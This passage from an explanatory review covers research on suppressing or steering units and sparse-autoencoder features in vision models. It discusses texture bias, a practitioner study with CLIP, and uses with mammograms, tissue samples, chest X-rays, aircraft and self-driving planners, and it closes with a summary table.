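| Gaussian blur | 43.0% | 77.3% |
| Frost | 66.6% | 81.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.5% | 87.0% |

Retraining the gains and constants on repainted photographs instead raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 on a set of 400 cue-conflict images. Texture answers fell from 39 to 13 on the 100 images whose texture belonged to one of the network's classes. An ordinary network's filters therefore already detect much of what it needs to classify by shape or cope with corruption, but the network gives these features too little weight.

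This result doesn't show that turning down texture detectors would have the same effect. Retraining could raise channel gains as well as lower them, and it used the same kind of corruption as the test. Nobody labelled the channels, so the most useful changes may have had little to do with texture detectors. It would be easy to label the channels and check whether the texture detectors received lower gains.

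Mummadi and colleagues also tried a method called style randomisation, which disturbs the channels during training. It replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature map X with random values m and s:

X′ = s · (X − μ)/σ + m

These two statistics carry much of a picture's style, so the network learns not to rely on them. When the training photographs were ordinary ones, style randomisation raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 86 out of 400. Accuracy on pictures cut into 16 shuffled pieces fell from 67% to 42%, which also suggests that the network relied less on local texture. The method treats every channel in a layer the same way, whether it detects stripes or ears.

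Other researchers choose which responses to silence by their strength. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) argues that a network's strongest responses mainly carry structure, such as the parts of an object, while the weaker ones mainly carry texture. In one experiment, the researchers compared textures generated from a network's responses with and without the strongest ones. They also silenced all but the strongest responses in already trained networks and tested the networks' shape bias.

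Keeping only the strongest activations is quite different from ablating texture detectors, because the selection of units changes with every picture. A stripe unit that responds strongly to a zebra would stay active, while an ear unit that responds weakly would be silenced. The benefit may also be limited to certain tasks. In Kayyam's experiments, a convolutional network with sparse activations relied more on shape for the striped squares and dotted circles, but the improvement didn't extend to textured versions of handwritten digits and clothing.

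A method that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2020 comes closer to targeting texture. Mummadi and colleagues describe it as similar to dropout but aimed at reducing texture bias. Shi and colleagues warn that a network needs a "sweet spot" between shape and texture to cope with new kinds of images.

### What suppression would cost

Some classes are hard to recognise without texture. A honeycomb or a dishcloth has a distinctive surface but no distinctive outline, so a classifier without the relevant detectors would have little information to identify it by. Across ImageNet as a whole, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate versions of ResNet-50 tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Accuracy also fell quickly when Hernandez and colleagues ablated units whose descriptions contained many adjectives, though many of those adjectives described colour or form rather than texture.

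The cost would depend on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests with ResNet-50 on five datasets each of everyday, medical and satellite or aerial pictures:

- On everyday pictures, smoothing away texture did little harm, while disrupting local shape did a lot.
- On medical pictures, removing colour usually did the most striking damage. Smoothing texture did moderate harm on tissue samples and blood cells, but little on retinas and skin lesions.
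- On satellite and aerial pictures, smoothing texture caused a large drop on all five datasets. Removing colour also hurt, and disrupting shape mattered less than on everyday pictures.

The last result makes sense because surface patterns distinguish many kinds of land, such as fields and residential areas. A satellite image classifier would be a poor candidate for broad texture suppression. A skin lesion classifier might lose little from it, but might not gain much either if it relies mainly on colour.

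The effect of suppression on overall accuracy depends on the mix of classes. In an invented example, suppression raises accuracy on corrupted pictures by 6 points for classes with a distinctive shape and lowers it by 30 points for classes with a distinctive texture. If the texture classes make up 10% of the pictures, overall accuracy rises by 2.4 points (0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 30). The gain shrinks to zero when they make up one sixth of the pictures, and at 20% overall accuracy falls by 1.2 points.

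The effect of ablating texture detectors should also depend on how the image is damaged. Noise adds fine detail that might activate these detectors wrongly, so ablating them could remove false evidence. Ablation would have less to correct in a blurred image, because blur removes fine detail and already weakens the detectors, and it may remove the little texture evidence that remains. This is only a prediction, but it fits the finding that the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures did better with noise and worse with blur.

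### What a direct test would need

A direct test could use an existing classifier and wouldn't require any training, but it would need careful controls:

1. **Check the units.** A texture label is not enough. The units should also pass the shift test of Cadena and colleagues and respond to the pattern in different colours.
2. **Ablate groups of increasing size.** Other units may compensate for a single missing detector. The test should use mean-ablation as well as zeroing.
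3. **Compare with other units from the same layers.** Random groups, object detectors and colour detectors should have similar average activity to the texture detectors. A further comparison group should cause the same loss of accuracy on clean pictures, because any damage to the network might change its shape bias.
4. **Count all the answers.** For cue-conflict images, the results should include shape answers, texture answers and answers that match neither. Suppression has helped only if shape answers increase, and not just their share.
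5. **Report each corruption and class separately.** An average could conceal a gain on noise and a loss on fog.
6. **Compare with simpler methods.** Smoothing the picture before classifying it also reduces texture and requires no unit labels. Retraining the channel gains would show how much better a well-chosen set of gains could do.
7. **Choose the units and settings on separate pictures.**

The test should also cover several architectures. Much of the evidence on texture bias comes from ResNet-50, where almost no early units passed the shift test, so an experiment on that network might have to use directions that combine several units.

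## Where has unit steering been tried, and can practitioners use it?

Practitioners can use steering to investigate why a model misclassified a particular picture. Eight people did so in an interview study, in sessions of about 40 minutes. It is less clear whether steering makes a model more accurate. Researchers have suppressed features in models for mammograms, tissue samples, chest X-rays and aircraft. Only those working on tissue samples and chest X-rays tried to improve results on new pictures, and their gains were either small or measured on few patients. None of the researchers chose units because they detect a texture.

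### Eight practitioners debug CLIP

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers use SemanticLens, a web tool for examining vision models. Only one of them had steered a model before. The tool splits CLIP's representation of a picture into SAE features and ranks them by an estimate of how much each contributes to the prediction:

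contribution = (feature's activation) × (gradient of the prediction's score with respect to that activation)

For each feature, the user sees a short description and some pictures that activate it strongly. A slider multiplies the feature's activation by a gain from 0 to 2, and the tool then reruns the prediction.

The participants worked on two kinds of error, with two pictures for each. In the first, words written on the picture misled CLIP, so that it labeled a banana "zebra", for example. In the second, CLIP predicted a lower-status job when a woman replaced a man in the picture. Participants first saw only the ranking and the descriptions, and got the sliders once they had a theory or had stopped making progress.

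All eight participants corrected the errors in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. Before they had the sliders, they all looked for features that seemed to go with the wrong answer. Once they had them, they all tested at least one feature by changing it and checking the new prediction. Seven suppressed suspicious features, and only two amplified features for the right answer. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the tool may have encouraged suppression, because its ranking starts with the features that contributed most to the wrong answer.

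The participants' reasons for trusting the explanations also changed. At first, two expressed strong trust because the explanations looked plausible and fitted the prediction. With the sliders, six based their trust on how the model responded when they changed a feature.

But correcting a prediction doesn't require understanding the error. The tool showed the true label beside each picture, so participants knew which answer to aim for. One corrected the prediction for the banana picture by amplifying banana features, which could work whatever had caused the mistake. Another corrected the written-word error on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the feature responsible. Only one of the eight participants understood that the slider multiplies a feature's activation. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights and one compared it to fine-tuning, so they might have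 expected the correction to apply to other pictures too.

### Ripple effects and single pictures

Three participants worried about ripple effects, in which changing one feature also alters others. Their concern is reasonable because SAE directions can overlap. One of the three proposed a score for the effect on the whole model, so that users could judge whether a local correction was worth the damage elsewhere.

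Three participants, one of whom also worried about ripple effects, warned that a change that corrects the classifier's answer for one picture may not help with others. In the invented zebra classifier, for example, the ablation that corrects the answer for the horse behind the striped fence makes the answer for every zebra wrong. Labarta and colleagues did not measure accuracy on other pictures after the participants' corrections.

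A study of eight people can't establish how common a behaviour is. Even if the eight had been a random sample of practitioners, the 95% confidence interval for "six of eight" would run from 35% to 97%, and "eight of eight" would be compatible with a true share as low as 63%. A small study is better at finding problems. If 30% of practitioners would raise a particular worry, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight would raise it.

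The sliders always came second, so practice with the tool may explain part of the change in how participants reasoned. The errors were also easy to spot, since the misleading words and the person's gender were visible in the picture. Labarta and colleagues say future studies should test subtler errors, including texture bias. A user can't see from a photograph of a cat whether the model relied on the fur or the outline, so guessing which feature to suppress would probably be harder.

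### Units that experts only read

Labarta and colleagues also demonstrate the tool on WhyLesionCLIP, a model for skin lesions. Writing the word "regular" over a picture of a melanoma made the model misclassify it, and suppressing a feature that responds to text restored the correct answer. This example involves only one picture and an artificially induced error, but it shows why doctors might want such a tool.

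An earlier medical project labelled units without changing them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, trained a ResNet-152 to sort patches of mammograms into normal, benign and malignant. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, too many for experts to inspect, so they selected the 20 units that most often had a large influence on each of the three classes. They defined a unit's influence on a patch as

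influence = (unit's highest activation anywhere in the patch) × (unit's weight for the class)

A radiologist and a medical physicist then looked at the patches that activated these 60 units most. At least one expert recognised a nameable medical finding in 45 of the units, such as "spiculation" (a mass with spiky edges) or "benign vascular calcifications". DeepMiner explains a prediction by listing the annotated units among the eight that influenced it most.

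Wu and colleagues did not ablate or amplify any units, so they did not test these explanations directly. In one case, the network classified a benign mass as malignant, and the most influential unit was a detector of calcified blood vessels, a harmless finding. Ablating that unit would have shown whether it caused the error.

The influence score can't replace this test, because the network averages each unit's activation map over its positions before applying the weight. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 at one of 49 positions and zero elsewhere, while another has an activation of 1 at every position. With equal weights, the first unit's influence score is ten times the second's, but ablating it would change the class score only about a fifth as much.

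### Ablating features in mammograms

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) changed the features of a mammogram classifier. The classifier uses Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and radiologists' reports, to detect masses or suspicious calcifications. A sparse autoencoder turned each position in the last layer's maps into 16,384 features. Nakka ranked these features by their average activation on images with the finding, and separately on images without it. He then set either the top features from both rankings or all the other features to zero.

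Accuracy here means the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random picture with the finding than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. With all the SAE's features in place, the fine-tuned classifiers scored 0.979 for calcifications and 0.855 for masses. In several cases, as few as ten features nearly recovered the original AUC, while ablating more than ten of the top features reduced it sharply. The classifier therefore depends on a small share of its features, like the scene classifier that could still recognise ski resorts with 20 of its 512 units.

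This is weaker evidence that the classifier uses medically meaningful features. Nakka chose the features by average activation, so a feature that is strongly active on every mammogram ranks high even if it does not help detect the finding. One such feature responded to the background and was active whether or not there were calcifications. The main results do not compare the chosen features with equally active features chosen at random, and they include no ablation that raised the AUC. Suppressing only the background features would have been a more useful test for someone who wants a better classifier.

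### Masking scanner features in tissue samples

Pictures of tissue vary with the scanner and the way a laboratory prepares the sample, and a classifier may learn these differences along with the signs of disease. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to remove them from a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years of surgery. They proceeded in four steps:

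1. Train an SAE on the output of H0-mini, a vision model for pathology, which turns 768 numbers into 3,840 features.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell from these features which of two scanning protocols produced a picture.
3. Set the features with the highest weights for the second protocol to zero.
4. Train the relapse classifier on the remaining features, using pictures from the first protocol only.

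Unlike with ordinary ablation, the relapse classifier therefore never learns to use the masked features. The table shows the average AUC on test patients.

| Input to the relapse classifier | Two familiar protocols | Four new protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Original 768 numbers | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features masked | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features masked | 0.692 | 0.622 |

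Most of the gain on the familiar protocols came from the SAE itself, and masking 256 features added less than 0.003. On the new protocols, masking 3,500 features gave an average gain of 0.008 over the original model, but the AUC on the "thin" protocol fell from 0.605 to 0.586.

Someone using this method would also have to choose how many features to mask. Results on the familiar protocols favour masking 256, but this did slightly worse on the new protocols than the original model. Masking 3,500 features leaves only 340, so part of the benefit may come from a simpler classifier rather than from removing scanner information in particular. Witte and colleagues compared their choice of features with a random one when measuring how the images cluster, but not in their main results for relapse prediction.

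### Chest drains in X-rays

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and would then miss untreated patients. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, created an extreme version of this problem with 1,152 training images in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

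They trained an SAE on the output of RAD-DINO, a vision model for X-rays, and had a language model inspect the 120 features that best separated the two classes. It rated 24 of them as clear signs of a tube or line. Fel and colleagues used these features to sort pictures into those likely and unlikely to show a drain, and took the average difference between the two groups' activations as the drain direction v. They then trained the classifier's final layer with a penalty for using this direction. In its simplest form, with w for the layer's weights, training minimises

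(classification error) + λ(w · v)²

When w · v is zero, moving the activations along v doesn't change the class score. Ablating v would also leave it unchanged, but without adjusting the other weights.

Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. Training on pictures with drains equally common in both classes raised it to 56.0%, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded this. The best versions penalised several related directions, not just one, perhaps because drains differ in position and angle. When Fel and colleagues computed the drain direction from human labels, methods that erase it from the activations also closed most of the gap, so the penalty was not essential.

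These results are promising, but the test set had only 25 patients per group, so each patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. An accuracy of 56% is also barely better than guessing between two answers. The method still depended on drain labels, although the language model did not see them. The 600 pictures used to find the direction came from a set that the researchers had balanced with those labels. They also needed the labels to choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation pictures.

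### Aircraft and driving

Suppressing one feature may do very little when a model spreads evidence across many features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing one SAE feature across the whole image lowered an aircraft classifier's margin for the correct class by only 0.113, averaged over eight features. Suppressing the feature only where it was most active lowered the margin by 0.007. Hiding parts of the image had much larger effects, which suggests that several features carry the evidence from each part.

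Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, steered a driving planner. The planner takes a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route (straight, left or right), proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. Because its output is a path rather than a category, a slightly stronger feature can make the planned braking slightly harder, whereas a classifier's answer stays the same until another class scores higher.

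Gagvani and colleagues used an image generator to edit the camera picture, turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian. They kept the route and past motion the same and recorded how much each feature's activation changed. Then they raised each feature directly and recorded the change in braking. If the planner uses a feature to recognise a reason to stop, the feature should respond to the edit, and raising it should increase braking.

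For the features that responded most to the edits, the two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. One likely reason is that the features contain much more than information from the camera. About two thirds of their variation came from the route and past motion alone.

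Some features steered braking reliably. Raising one increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was normally most active. But this feature belonged to a group that was most active during fast driving on a straight route, when the planner braked slightly less than average. Someone choosing features by the scenes that activate them would probably not have picked it to slow the car down.

Gagvani and colleagues tested the planner only on recorded scenes, so its decisions never affected what the camera recorded next, and the results don't show whether steering would make driving safer. They reduced the error of the selected paths by 3.44% without steering, by feeding the features into a small additional network that corrects the planner's scores. The same network reduced the error by 2.74% when it received the planner's ordinary activations instead.

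The table below shows what researchers changed in each domain and how they measured the result. It does not cover satellite images, although classifiers for those depend heavily on texture.

| Domain and source | Model | Kind of unit | Intervention | Accuracy on new data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and jobs, Labarta and colleagues | Two CLIP models | SAE features, such as text and gender | Suppressed or amplified by hand, one picture at a time | No |
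| Skin lesions, Labarta and colleagues | WhyLesionCLIP | SAE feature for text | Suppressed in one picture | No |
| Mammograms, Wu and colleagues | ResNet-152 | Convolutional units for medical findings | None, experts only labelled them | Only for the unchanged network |
| Mammograms, Nakka | Mammo-CLIP | SAE features most active with or without a finding | Ablated in groups | AUC on one dataset, with no gain reported |
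| Prostate tissue, Witte and colleagues | H0-mini with a relapse classifier | SAE features linked to a scanning protocol | Masked before training the classifier | Yes, with small and uneven gains on four new protocols |
| Chest X-rays, Fel and colleagues | RAD-DINO with a linear classifier | Directions found with SAE features for tubes | Penalised during training | Yes, with a large gain on 100 test patients |
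| Aircraft, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* | Aircraft classifier | Eight selected SAE features | Suppressed one at a time | No gain reported, only small changes in class scores |
| Driving, Gagvani and colleagues | Single-camera planner | SAE features for route, motion and scene | Raised one at a time | No, only changes in the planned path in recorded scenes |
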